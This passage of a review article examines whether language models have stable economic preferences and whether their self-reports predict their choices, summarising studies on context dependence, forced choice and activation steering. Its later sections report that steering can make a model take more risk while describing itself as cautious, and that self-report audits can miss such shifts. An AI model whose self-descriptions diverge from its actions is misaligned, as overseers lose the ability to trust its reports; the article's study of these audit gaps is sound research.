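But with a language model, this is the easier half of the problem, because the two games are nearly the same prompt. It would be more useful to know whether a hypothetical game predicts what a model does in a different kind of task. The evidence from humans on that question is mixed, as the results on smoking and donations show.

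The arguments for self-ratings apply less well to language models. Frey and colleagues suggest that people rate themselves consistently because they recall episodes from their own lives. A chatbot in a new session has no record of its earlier choices, although training on such choices can leave traces in its weights. Stability over six months is also to be expected from a model whose weights haven't changed. It is unclear whom a model compares itself with when it rates its patience, since its training text describes both people and other AI systems. The human findings can't show that self-ratings and choices differ in models for the same reasons, but they make it less surprising that researchers could steer a model's self-rated risk taking without reliably changing the risks it took.

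If the two kinds of item measure different things, combining them into one score can hide a difference that a researcher needs to know about. The Global Preference Survey computes risk taking as 0.473 times the standardised answer to the hypothetical lotteries plus 0.527 times the standardised self-rating. Suppose a model scores +1 on the lotteries, because it gambles readily, and −0.9 on the self-rating, because its developer trained it to sound careful. Its combined score is almost zero, the same as that of a model that is average on both.

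## The case that a model has no single preference to measure

A language model may have no stable preference for a survey or a game to measure. Someone who calls herself cautious and then gambles in a laboratory is the same person both times, so we can ask which measure describes her better. A model's answers come from p(a | x, θ), and the weights θ produce no answer without a prompt x. The prompt may cast the model as a financial adviser or a gambler, and a bare question leaves it in the role of the helpful assistant that its developer trained it to play. If each prompt brings out a different attitude to risk, it is unclear which attitude belongs to the model. A self-rating and a lottery would then both measure the model together with its prompt, and neither would be a valid measure of the model alone.

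### Roles and standing instructions

Changing a model's role can greatly change how it plays. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 played simulated gambling machines as a rich, a middle-income or a poor person. Every session as a poor or middle-income player lasted longer than the longest session as a rich one. The poor player had a starting balance of $50 and an explicit goal of survival, so the prompts changed the circumstances as well as the character. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), models played a game about a race to develop AI. Moving from the lowest to the highest of six prompted risk attitudes raised their share of unsafe moves by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

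These results show only that a model follows instructions when it is told to take risks. It may still have a stable preference of its own, just as an actor who plays a miser may be generous at home. Evidence that a model has no stable preference apart from the roles it is given would be a stronger argument against the idea that it has a single preference to measure.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked inside two open models for a preference that persists across personas and found no clear sign of one. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks and calculated a utility for every task from these choices. They then fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations that predicts the utilities. The utilities of a prompted "evil" persona correlated with those of the normal assistant at −0.15. But the assistant's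 probe, applied to activations from the evil persona, predicted that persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24. The model therefore seems to represent what each persona favours in partly the same way, even though the personas apparently favour different things.

Tests of consistency can't detect whether a model's preferences vary with the role it plays, because each role can have a perfectly consistent preference of its own. Wang and colleagues made 112 comparisons between models with and without an assigned gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. They found no significant change in the index of consistency, although the personas did change choices in their games.

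Most users never assign a role, but developers often do it for them with a system prompt, instructions that precede the user's text. *Benevolent Dictators?* tested commercial chatbots' system prompts on eight models in the dictator game. Short, generic prompts mostly made little difference, but the long one from DeepSeek's chatbot made four of the models markedly more generous. A researcher who reports a model's default generosity therefore has to report its system prompt too. Gemini also gave away far more when the stake was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin".

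### One choice in five kinds of text

The claim that models do have stable values comes largely from *Utility Engineering* (2025). It had models choose between pairs of outcomes, fitted a utility to each outcome, and concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models become larger. Its robustness checks included translating the questions, rephrasing them and putting unrelated text before them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked whether such values persist when the task changes.

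Five models answered the same questions while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. A line before the question named the kind of text, and a line after the options was an instruction to reason within that context. A neutral version contained only the question. In every version, the model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before it chose.

One experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, such as having better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The other compared 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, owing $10,000 or a nuclear war. Neither measured any of the six economic preferences, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

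| Model | Country comparisons that changed | Outcome ranks that changed | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 12% | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 17% | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 29% | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 33% | 18% | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 33% | 3.68× |
| Average | 37% | 22% | 2.47× |

The percentages show how often two contexts gave significantly different results. The exchange rate between two outcomes is the ratio of their utilities, measured from a zero point of "no change". If saving a life is worth twice as much as a million dollars in one context and four times as much in another, the rate differs by a factor of 2. For each pair of outcomes, the table gives the factor between the largest and smallest rates across the five contexts. For human lives against a million dollars, the typical factor was 1.84.

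The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed. The average correlation between the rankings in two contexts was 0.96, because outcomes such as nuclear war were unattractive in every context. Most changes were among similar outcomes, such as lives saved in different regions. But Claude's ranking of sums of money, which should be about as objective as any, had a correlation of only 0.60 between its two most different contexts, because a Reddit post changed how it ranked debts.

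Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama 70B with paraphrased questions and different temperatures, to compare the effect of context with that of smaller changes. Context produced significant differences in 22 of 60 tests, paraphrasing in 3 of 30, and temperature in 8 of 150. The temperature rate, about 5 percent, is what chance alone would produce at the usual significance threshold.

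The paper's claim that context matters more than option order is less secure, because the design balances order instead of measuring its effect. For countries, the test also excludes the roughly 20 percent of trials in which the two orders gave inconsistent answers. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), reordering multiple-choice options substantially changed the choices of all six models, while paraphrasing changed few outcomes. Option position also decided many close choices in the portfolio experiment.

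The exchange rates probably overstate the instability. The largest of five noisy estimates exceeds the smallest even if context has no effect, and a ratio becomes erratic when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. This may partly explain why the factor averages 38 at the 95th percentile.

It is also unclear whose preference changed. A video blogger speaks in the first person, so a model that writes the script has to express the blogger's taste in countries. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. This distinction doesn't matter to someone who relies on the text, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know the model's default preference, which might be stable when the model answers for itself.

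The neutral version doesn't settle this, though, because it is itself one context among several, and often an outlier. Compared with their average across contexts, all five models favoured richer countries in the neutral version and poorer ones in the video script. The same problem applies to a survey item with no surrounding task.

### When a model may answer "depends"

In the tests described so far, the models had to choose. A model that must answer A or B will give an answer that looks like a preference, even if it has no view. If a model's logit for "privacy" exceeds its logit for "creativity" by only 0.01, it will choose privacy about half the time at a temperature of 1, which correctly looks like indifference, but every time at a temperature near zero.

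Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values should take priority, using 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The models could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent across models, and a forced-choice format would have recorded all of these answers as preferences.

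The neutral answers also affect how well a model's stated preferences appear to match its choices. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the 16 values by how often a model preferred them in the abstract. They then ranked them again by which values its decisions favoured in 3,000 dilemmas, such as what an AI system monitoring a clinical trial should do. They left out neutral answers from both rankings and calculated the correlation between them under three protocols:

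- With forced choices in both parts, the correlation varied widely between models. It was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B.
- With neutral answers allowed only in the abstract questions, it rose for most models, and reached about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B.
- With neutral answers allowed in the dilemmas too, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 suggests that forced answers had added a lot of noise. If noise were the whole explanation, the attenuation formula would put the reliability of Llama's forced ranking at no more than (0.2/0.7)², or about 0.08. The ranking could be almost entirely arbitrary, and asking again would not have revealed this, because the researchers always took the most probable answer and so got nearly the same ranking each time.

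The fall to zero is harder to interpret. Some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, so their second ranking rested on the few decisions that remained. For these models, a correlation near zero shows that there were too few decisions to base a ranking on, not that their choices contradict their stated values.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking of values into its system prompt and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. If one ranking already guided the model's choices, this instruction should not have reduced the agreement between the stated ranking and those choices. It often did, and consistently so for the Claude models.

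*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found a similar effect with a rating scale. A model appeared to value some countries above others on a four-point scale, but this ranking disappeared when the researchers added a neutral option.

A neutral answer isn't always more honest than a forced one. Developers train chatbots to avoid taking sides, so a model may say "it depends" out of trained politeness. But "it depends" is also the right answer when a question asks whether privacy matters more than security and gives no details. *Utility Engineering* defends forced choice differently, arguing that a model can express indifference by always choosing the option labelled A. Averaging the model's answers over both orders of the options then correctly produces a tie.

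Forced choice is less of a problem in economic price lists, because they are designed to locate the point of indifference. An arbitrary answer in the one row where a respondent is indifferent reduces accuracy only slightly. A model with no attitude to risk would have no clear switching point, or one that moved when the order of the options changed. A single forced question can't distinguish such a model from one with a firm preference.

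### Evidence for a stable attitude to risk

If context determined everything, a model's attitude to risk should not carry over from one kind of task to another. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three very different tasks. The models steered a drone through a grid with walls and an unseen wind, assigned patients to one of five levels of urgency, and divided money among assets with low, medium and high volatility.

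In every task, the models also rated the danger from 0 to 100. This is meant to separate a model that overlooks a risk from one that notices it and takes it anyway. Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions into five levels, from most cautious to most aggressive, and estimated the expected level E(x) at each perceived risk x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model's risk attitude is the average over the whole range:

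risk attitude = ∫ E(x) dx from 0 to 1

They first repeated the same situations 30 times each, at low, moderate and high risk, with no memory between trials. Among trials with similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7 percent of the time and Grok 4 did so 80 percent of the time. Most models' danger ratings were also stable, but Qwen3 Max's ratings in the drone task had a standard deviation of about half their average.

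The team then ran 100 trials per task with varying conditions and ranked the models by risk attitude in each task.

| Task | Most cautious | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Most aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4 |
| Triage | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 |
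| Investment | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 |

Five of the six models rank in the same order in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most cautious in triage and investment but the most aggressive with the drone. Sun and colleagues exclude Grok and report perfect agreement between the three rankings (Kendall's W = 1, p = 0.017). With all six models, the printed ranks give a W of 0.62 and, by the same approximation, a p-value of about 0.10. All six models do rank in the same order in triage and investment, a match that two random orderings would produce only once in 720 times.

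Most of the ranking held across prompts that differed in both subject and role, such as one addressed to a drone pilot and another to an investment analyst. This is the best evidence against the view that a model has no risk attitude of its own.

But the models' habits in rating danger could also explain this result. Suppose two models make identical investments in identical markets, but one rates the danger at 40 and the other at 70. The second will look more aggressive because it takes the same risks despite its higher rating. A habit of giving high or low ratings could carry over from triage to investment, just as a taste for risk could. Comparing the models' decisions in identical situations, without the ratings, would help to separate the two.

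The drone measure counts moves up and down as cautious corrections, but the wind pushes the drone left and right, so those moves may mostly be detours around walls. This flaw might explain Grok's reversal, but it also makes the agreement among the other five models less convincing.

The models' ranking by sensitivity to danger, meaning how sharply a model becomes more cautious as the danger rating rises, changed across tasks. One model could therefore be more cautious than another on average but less cautious in the most dangerous situations.

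*AI Revealed Preferences* provides further evidence of stable tendencies in 20 models that had to perform the task they chose. The gap between the most and least popular kinds of question typically corresponded to a 97 percent chance of choosing the more popular kind, and more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences. These results are compatible with Trhlik and colleagues' finding that their most capable model was the most sensitive to context, because a model can become more consistent within each context while the differences between contexts grow.

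### People also change with the context

If dependence on context ruled out a preference, people would have few preferences. People insure their houses and also buy lottery tickets, but few economists would stop measuring risk taking because of this. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, 341 people completed a paid risk task before playing the AI race, and their scores had almost no correlation with how often they played unsafe (−0.015). The behavioural tasks in the study by Frey and colleagues also barely correlated with one another.

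Some of the context dependence in models follows rules known from people, and behaviour that varies predictably with context can still be measured. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested cues that suggest either pleasure or practical use, and found that they changed how often models chose the premium version of a product. As a theory of human choice predicts, the cues had more effect on products that could serve either purpose than on products that clearly served one.

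It helps to split a model's score into parts:

score = the model's general tendency + the effect of the context + the interaction of model and context + noise

If a context makes every model more generous by the same amount, the scores change but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if the context affects models differently, which is called an interaction. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports both weak and strong interactions in trust games with ChatGPT-4, Bard and Claude. Giving the models a selfish or unselfish role changed their play 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching models did. For the amounts returned, which measure positive reciprocity, the interactions were weak, so the ranking should stay roughly the same when the role changes. For the amounts sent, which measure trust, the interactions were about as large as the effect of the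 role.

Researchers can reduce the interaction by averaging over contexts. Let V be the variance of the general tendency between models and W the variance of the interaction. Ignoring noise, the correlation between two averages, each over k different contexts, is

V / (V + W/k)

If V and W are equal, scores from two single contexts correlate at 0.5, and averages over four contexts correlate at 0.8. A general tendency can therefore be measurable even when a single context gives a poor measure of it. Researchers can instead give up the general claim and validate a measure for one stated context, such as a particular system prompt and role. The survey item and the game must then share that context. Otherwise, a self-rating from a chatbot with no assigned role may fail to predict the choices of an "investment analyst" only because the role changed.

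### How much stability an investing agent needs

Suppose a firm wants to choose the more cautious of two models to invest for a client. Both models may take more risk with one prompt than with another, but the firm only needs the same model to be the more cautious one across the prompts it will use.

Predicting how much the agent will put into shares requires a stable level. In a standard textbook model, the best share of wealth to hold in a risky asset is

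share = expected return above the safe rate / (γ × variance of the return)

where γ is the investor's risk aversion. With an extra return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 18 percent, a γ of 2.5 implies putting 62 percent of the money in shares, and a γ of 5 implies 31 percent. A change by a factor of two, which is less than the median change that Trhlik and colleagues found in exchange rates between outcomes, would halve the client's holding.

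Some changes in a model's risk attitude are desirable. An agent should take less risk when it learns that the client will retire next year, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* showed that a firm can even fine-tune a model towards a chosen risk attitude. The layout of the data shouldn't matter, but the compact table lowered Ministral's estimated risk aversion enough to move it from the safer to the riskier portfolio in the earlier example. To validate a measure for this agent, the firm should hold the role, the client and the system prompt fixed, and vary the layout, the wording and the order of the options.

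A promise that the agent will never gamble with a client's savings requires much more, because a single context in which it gambles would break the promise. An average over contexts can't rule out such a context, and a test with a bare question may miss it. In the neutral version of the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ranked preventing "AI self-modification" above preventing a death. When it was writing a school essay, it did so for deaths in six of seven world regions.

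## Whether what models say about themselves predicts what they choose

Asking an investing agent how it treats risk costs an auditor far less than simulating a month of trading, but the answer helps only if it predicts what the agent does. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 test this directly, though they use personality scales, statements of intention and general principles instead of the items in the Preference Survey Module.

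Most of these tests compare runs of a single model, whereas the Bonn study by Falk and colleagues compared people with one another. The researchers vary the temperature, the random seed or the system prompt, and check whether runs with higher self-reported risk taking also have riskier choices. A test equivalent to the Bonn study would give many models the same item and the same game, and check whether models with higher self-reported risk taking also make riskier choices.

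Self-reports can predict how models differ from each other in risk taking without predicting how one model's behaviour varies. Suppose one model always rates its risk taking at about 3 and turns over about 5 cards in a game, while another rates itself at about 7 and turns over about 15, and the small differences between runs of the same model are noise. The ratings then distinguish the two models perfectly but don't predict which runs of either model will be riskier. The correlation between models is what an auditor needs to choose between them, but checking whether a new system prompt has made a model more reckless requires the correlation within that model.

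### Personality questionnaires

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 chat models two long questionnaires. One measures the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other measures self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. In separate sessions, the models did tasks on risk taking, social bias, honesty about their own knowledge, and sycophancy (the tendency to give in to a user's opinion).

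The risk task was the Columbia Card Task, which two of the later experiments also use. A player sees 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards. Each gain card adds a fixed number of points, while a loss card subtracts a large number of points and ends the round. In the version for language models, the player chooses in advance how many cards to turn over, and a higher number counts as more risk taking.

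The number of cards a model turns over also depends on its arithmetic. Suppose one card costs 250 points and the other 31 win 10 points each. The first card is worth (31 × 10 − 250)/32, or about 2 points, on average. After six safe cards, the seventh is worth (25 × 10 − 250)/26, or nothing on average. A player who cares only about the average result plans to turn over six or seven cards. A model that turns over 15 may be risk-seeking, or it may have miscalculated. The price lists in Bonn needed much less calculation.

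Han and colleagues found that language models' self-reports were orderly but predicted behaviour poorly. When they compared six models before and after the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the spread of repeated Big Five answers fell by 40 percent, and the traits became related to one another much as they are in people. They then ran each model with three system prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions, and used regressions to relate traits to behaviour. About 24 percent of the links were statistically significant. Of these, 52 percent had the direction known from research on people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, with 82 percent of its links in the human direction.

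Human findings are an odd standard for judging whether a model's self-reports predict its behaviour. If a model reliably turned over fewer cards in runs where it reported high openness, its self-reports would predict its behaviour well, but the result would count as a failure because open people tend to take more risks. The 52 percent figure is therefore mainly evidence against measurement invariance. The 24 percent figure is more relevant to prediction, and it is well above the roughly 5 percent expected by chance at the usual threshold. The self-reports may carry some information, but a researcher can't use human results to guess the direction of the relationship.

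Han and colleagues also told the models to adopt personalities. An instruction to be agreeable strongly raised self-rated agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. A self-disciplined persona raised self-rated self-regulation but had no significant effect on the card game under any of three prompting methods. This is consistent with the experiments in which a prompted attitude to risk greatly changed a model's play, because those prompts named the behaviour, while the self-disciplined persona left the model to infer that it should choose fewer cards.

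### General principles and particular choices

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about principles instead of traits. They wrote 23 general questions, on risk, reciprocity, fairness and morality among other subjects, and put each to the models in ten paraphrases. The share of answers in favour of a principle counts as the stated preference. The team then posed specific choices, such as one between two investments, in which each option followed one of two competing principles. They started a fresh session for every prompt on the chatbots' websites, because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stay consistent with it. Their measure is

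deviation = |share of choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|

A model that always endorses a principle and then chooses at random would score 0.5. The table shows the average deviations.

| Subject | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Reciprocity | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Equality and fairness | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Morality | 0.24 | 0.42 |

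A deviation above 0.5 means that most of the choices went against the principle the model had favoured. GPT-4.1's deviation was above 0.5 on three of the four reciprocity questions and one of the six risk questions. On that risk question it was 1, a complete reversal. Gemini's deviation was below 0.5 on every risk and reciprocity question.

These figures overstate the inconsistency, because a consistent chooser can have a high deviation. Someone who generally prefers to avoid risk may still accept a gamble with generous odds. If half of the gambles are generous, she accepts that half, and her choices deviate from her firm general answer by 0.5. Gu and colleagues deliberately vary such trade-offs. In one moral question, a car can save five pedestrians by hitting one other person, and in a variant it has to hit two.

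Some of the general questions are also about people's preferences, not the model's own. One is whether people put looks above financial success when choosing a partner, while in the matching task the model chooses a date as a man called Peter. A model could describe people correctly and still choose differently as Peter.

Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, but the printed values are unreliable. On one risk question, Gemini has a divergence of 0.000, which would mean that the two distributions were identical, yet its deviation is 0.312.

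### Questions about the task itself

Broad traits predict particular actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Asking about the action itself works better. People's intentions, for example, correlate with their behaviour at about 0.47. The Theory of Planned Behaviour, an influential theory in social psychology, holds that people act on their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the action, what they feel others expect of them and how much control they think they have.

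*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of question in 11 models, using the same four kinds of task as the earlier study. For the card game, the researchers asked each model how far it intended to follow a particular strategy, either seeking gains or avoiding losses. The model then played in the same session, with its answers still in the prompt but no instruction to follow the strategy. Each model produced about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per task, from two strategies and 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt.

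Without the implicit-bias task, the average correlation was 0.40, which is within the usual range for people. The highest correlation was 0.67, for the attitude scale on honesty, and intentions about sycophancy reached 0.47. In the card game, intentions predicted play better than the other scales did, but the correlation was only 0.22, which explains about 5 percent of the variation between runs. The correlation was 0.14 for perceived control and 0.02 for attitude.

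The implicit-bias task measures how strongly a model associates social groups with stereotypes. Stated intention to avoid bias had a correlation of −0.59 with unbiased behaviour, meaning that models gave more stereotyped answers in runs where they stated a stronger intention. Kocielnik and colleagues expected intentions to have little control over such associations and count the negative result as consistent with theory, although in people the correlation is usually weak and positive.

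Models' Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about their behaviour. Only three of 88 correlations were significant, and two of those had the wrong sign. Noise partly explains this. When the team repeated a setting in another session, a model's openness scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.01, so the variation in those scores was not real and couldn't predict behaviour. Having the models play 30 different characters raised the repeat correlation for openness to 0.61, but the Big Five still didn't predict how a model's behaviour differed between characters.

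The averages hide wide differences between models. Over all tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.72 for Qwen3 235B, but −0.11 for Phi-4 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models at the two ends of this range come from the same developer, so an auditor who found that one model's self-reports predicted its choices couldn't assume the same of the other.

The high correlations are also weaker evidence than 54 pairs of observations would suggest. In three of the tasks, the points form two separate clouds, one for each strategy in the questionnaire. If every run with one questionnaire had a self-report of 6 and a behaviour score of 0.9, and every run with the other had 4 and 0.6, the correlation would be 1, even though it rested on a single difference between two questionnaires. The card game gave the weakest of the positive results, but it is the most informative in this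 respect because it was the only task in which self-report and behaviour also varied together among runs with the same questionnaire.

### When the earlier answer stays in the prompt

A correlation within one session need not involve a disposition. Let q be the questionnaire, s the model's answers to it and g the game. A model that plays in the same session draws its choice a from

p(a | q, s, g, θ)

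In a new session, it draws from

p(a | g, θ)

A model's self-report could predict its play perfectly within a session even if the model had no attitude to risk. Such a model might answer the question about its intentions at random. Because its training makes it likely to continue a text in the same vein, it would then turn over 18 cards if it had answered that it intended to go for gains, and 8 otherwise. If the question and the game were in separate sessions, the correlation would be zero.

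The questions alone could have the same effect, even without the model's answers. A page of items about a gain-seeking strategy makes that strategy prominent, which may raise both the stated intention and the number of cards. A researcher could separate the effect of the questions from that of the answers by keeping the questions and replacing the model's answers with different ones. Kocielnik and colleagues didn't test this, but their results show how strong the combined effect is.

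| Before the card game, the model answered | Average cards turned over |
|---|---|
| Nothing (separate session) | 8.9 |
| Questions on a loss-averse strategy | 8.1 |
| Questions on a gain-seeking strategy | 18.9 |
| The Big Five questionnaire | 13.2 |

Questions about seeking gains more than doubled the number of cards. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention the game, raised the number by about half. Falk and colleagues kept the survey and the game a week apart to avoid such effects in people.

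Asking a model about its independence and then testing it in the same conversation could badly mislead a safety audit, because the questions themselves make the model act more independently. A model that had first answered questions about independent judgement almost never gave in to another person's opinion. It gave in 43 percent of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain, and 55 percent of the time with no questions.

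### Separate sessions

A new session removes this influence. Kocielnik and colleagues matched the two sessions only by temperature, seed and system prompt. The table shows the correlations that remained. The last two columns show how consistent the self-reports and the behaviour each were between the two set-ups.

| Task and scale | Same session | Separate sessions | Self-report, repeated | Behaviour, repeated |
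|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy, intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game, intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the models still described themselves in much the same way, but these descriptions no longer predicted their behaviour, as we would expect if the questionnaire had created the link. Associations in the implicit-bias task hardly changed between sessions, and neither did their negative correlation with stated intentions.

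For the card game, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.12, and a correlation of 0.12 explains between 1 and 2 percent of the variation. The drop is not statistically significant, and the correlation was already weak, although the paper's appendix calls the change a collapse.

Noise limits what we can conclude from this result. If we treat the last two columns as reliabilities, the attenuation formula gives a maximum observable correlation of √(0.23 × 0.41), or 0.31, in the card game, even if intentions and play shared the same cause. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.12 by 0.31 gives a corrected estimate of 0.39. This is probably too high, because the behaviour column compares play with and without a questionnaire in the prompt and so understates the game's reliability. The data are compatible with a moderate link obscured by noisy answers, or with almost no link. In either case, these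 intention items are not usable in practice, because an auditor sees only the noisy answers.

Hardly any model was close to the average correlation of 0.53 for honesty. Three models had correlations of 0.86 or more, and seven had 0.15 or less. Over all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. It was the only model that Han and colleagues had found clearly above chance, so its good result there did not carry over to a different questionnaire.

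Changing only the temperature and seed may give a model no stable differences in disposition to report. Kocielnik and colleagues addressed this by assigning the 30 characters, which should differ in their dispositions. The self-reports became more stable across sessions, but none of the nine models without a clearly positive correlation gained one. For honesty, the average fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Giving a chatbot a cautious character may therefore change how it describes itself much more reliably than how cautiously it acts.

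### Comparing models with one another

The comparison between models is the closest to the one in Bonn, but there is little evidence on it. In the same-session data, models with higher average neuroticism scores took fewer risks in the card game (standardised slope 0.63). So the Big Five predict nothing across runs of one model, but they do predict choices in some comparisons between models.

The neuroticism result is one of eight the team tested. The only other significant result, between openness and implicit bias, had the opposite sign to the one expected. For the intention items on the card game, the slope between models was 0.24. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude in an appendix that self-reports are useful for choosing between models, but most of their slopes are small or uncertain. With 11 models, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5 percent level.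 With so few respondents, none of the two-item scores in the Bonn study except trust would have been significant.

The questionnaires were also in the prompt when the models played, so a model's average number of cards in these data is not its default. A cleaner comparison would run the questionnaires and the game in separate sessions and test many more models.

### Steering self-report and behaviour separately

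A correlation between self-report and behaviour can't show whether both depend on the same thing inside a model. Kocielnik and colleagues studied this by steering four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3), which means adding a direction to their activations. If one internal representation of risk taking controls both self-report and behaviour, adding the right direction should change both.

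To build a direction, the team recorded a model's activations in risk-seeking and risk-averse cases and subtracted the averages:

v = average activations in risk-seeking cases − average activations in risk-averse cases

They scaled v to a standard length and added it at several layers, once with a positive and once with a negative sign. The difference between the two results is the swing. The cases came from four kinds of source:

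- descriptions of people who take or avoid risks, such as someone who seeks thrills;
- Big Five profiles typical of risk takers, with no mention of risk;
- instructions for the task, such as "Take maximum risks";
- the model's own choices, sorted by how many cards it was inclined to turn over, with no description at all.

The team measured behaviour with the card game and with a balloon game, in which each pump earns money until the balloon bursts and the earnings are lost. For self-report, they used the Big Five and a questionnaire on how likely the respondent would be to do 30 risky things, from gambling to dangerous sports. Instead of sampling answers, they read the probabilities directly. The score in the card game, for instance, is the log-odds of turning over more than half of the 32 cards:

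log P(more than 16) − log P(16 or fewer)

Adding any direction disturbs a model somewhat, so the team repeated the procedure with eight random directions per model. They counted an effect only if the average swing went the intended way and lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for the random directions. They also varied the wording, the layers and an unrelated role in the prompt, so no result would depend on one arbitrary choice. The table gives the median swings, measured in standard deviations of the swings from the random directions.

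| Direction built from | Swing in behaviour | Swing in self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risky activities) |

Directions derived from the two kinds of personality description changed self-report in 31 of 40 cases and behaviour in none, where a case is one combination of method, model and game. At doses up to eight times the standard, their average effect on behaviour stayed within the range seen with random directions. Directions derived from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 cases but had only a weak effect on self-report.

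The swing of 42 is smaller than it sounds, because random directions hardly affect the games. In the card game, one of these directions produced a typical swing of 0.85 in log-odds, enough to raise the chance of turning over more than half the cards from 40 to 61 percent.

Steering directions derived from task instructions seemed to affect both what the model said about itself and what it chose, but a further control mostly accounts for the effect on its choices. An instruction to flip as many cards as possible mentions large quantities as well as risk, so the resulting direction may make the model favour large numbers. The team built 12 directions for such shortcuts, including quantities, task wording and answer format, and subtracted the part of each steering direction that pointed along them. The instruction directions then kept only 32 percent of their effect on behaviour and no longer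 had more effect than random directions. The directions derived from the model's own choices kept 74 percent of theirs.

Finally, the team combined a direction that moves behaviour with one that moves self-report. When both pointed towards risk or both towards caution, behaviour and self-report moved together 91 percent of the time. When the team reversed the self-report direction, behaviour and self-report moved opposite ways in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. Combining the directions can therefore make a model take more risks while it describes itself as more cautious.

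### Self-report as an audit

The experiments with trait descriptions show that a model's self-report is easy to change without changing its choices. This matters when a developer has a reason to make a model sound careful, or does so unintentionally by giving it a reassuring character. The experiments don't by themselves show that self-reports are uninformative, since a self-report may still predict choices when nothing has been done to alter it.

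The opposite case is more troubling for an audit. Steering made the models take more risk, but their self-reports barely changed, so an audit that relied on them would probably miss the shift.

But these directions may not have changed the models' attitude to risk in general, because they kept only 7 percent of their effect when the researchers tried them on the other game. A direction from the balloon game, for example, moved the log-odds by 1.63 in that game and by 0.03 in the card game, so the models became more willing to pump balloons but hardly more willing to turn over cards. Even if a model's self-reports were perfectly accurate, that change should not affect its answers to a questionnaire about personality or dangerous sports. On this reading, the researchers found no general disposition that the self-reports could have missed, which fits the view that a model has no single attitude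 to risk.

Either explanation counts against using a general self-rating to predict a specific behaviour. Either the model has a general attitude to risk and its self-report didn't follow the changes in its play, or it has no such attitude and a question about its general willingness to take risks has nothing to measure. Training may still link self-report and behaviour where steering doesn't, since models that learned to make risky choices in the training experiments then described themselves as risk seekers.

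Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that auditors with access to a model's weights should check whether the directions that move its self-report also move its behaviour. Auditors of a closed model can't do that, but they can still measure the behaviour they care about and ask for the self-report in a different session.

### How far the results reach

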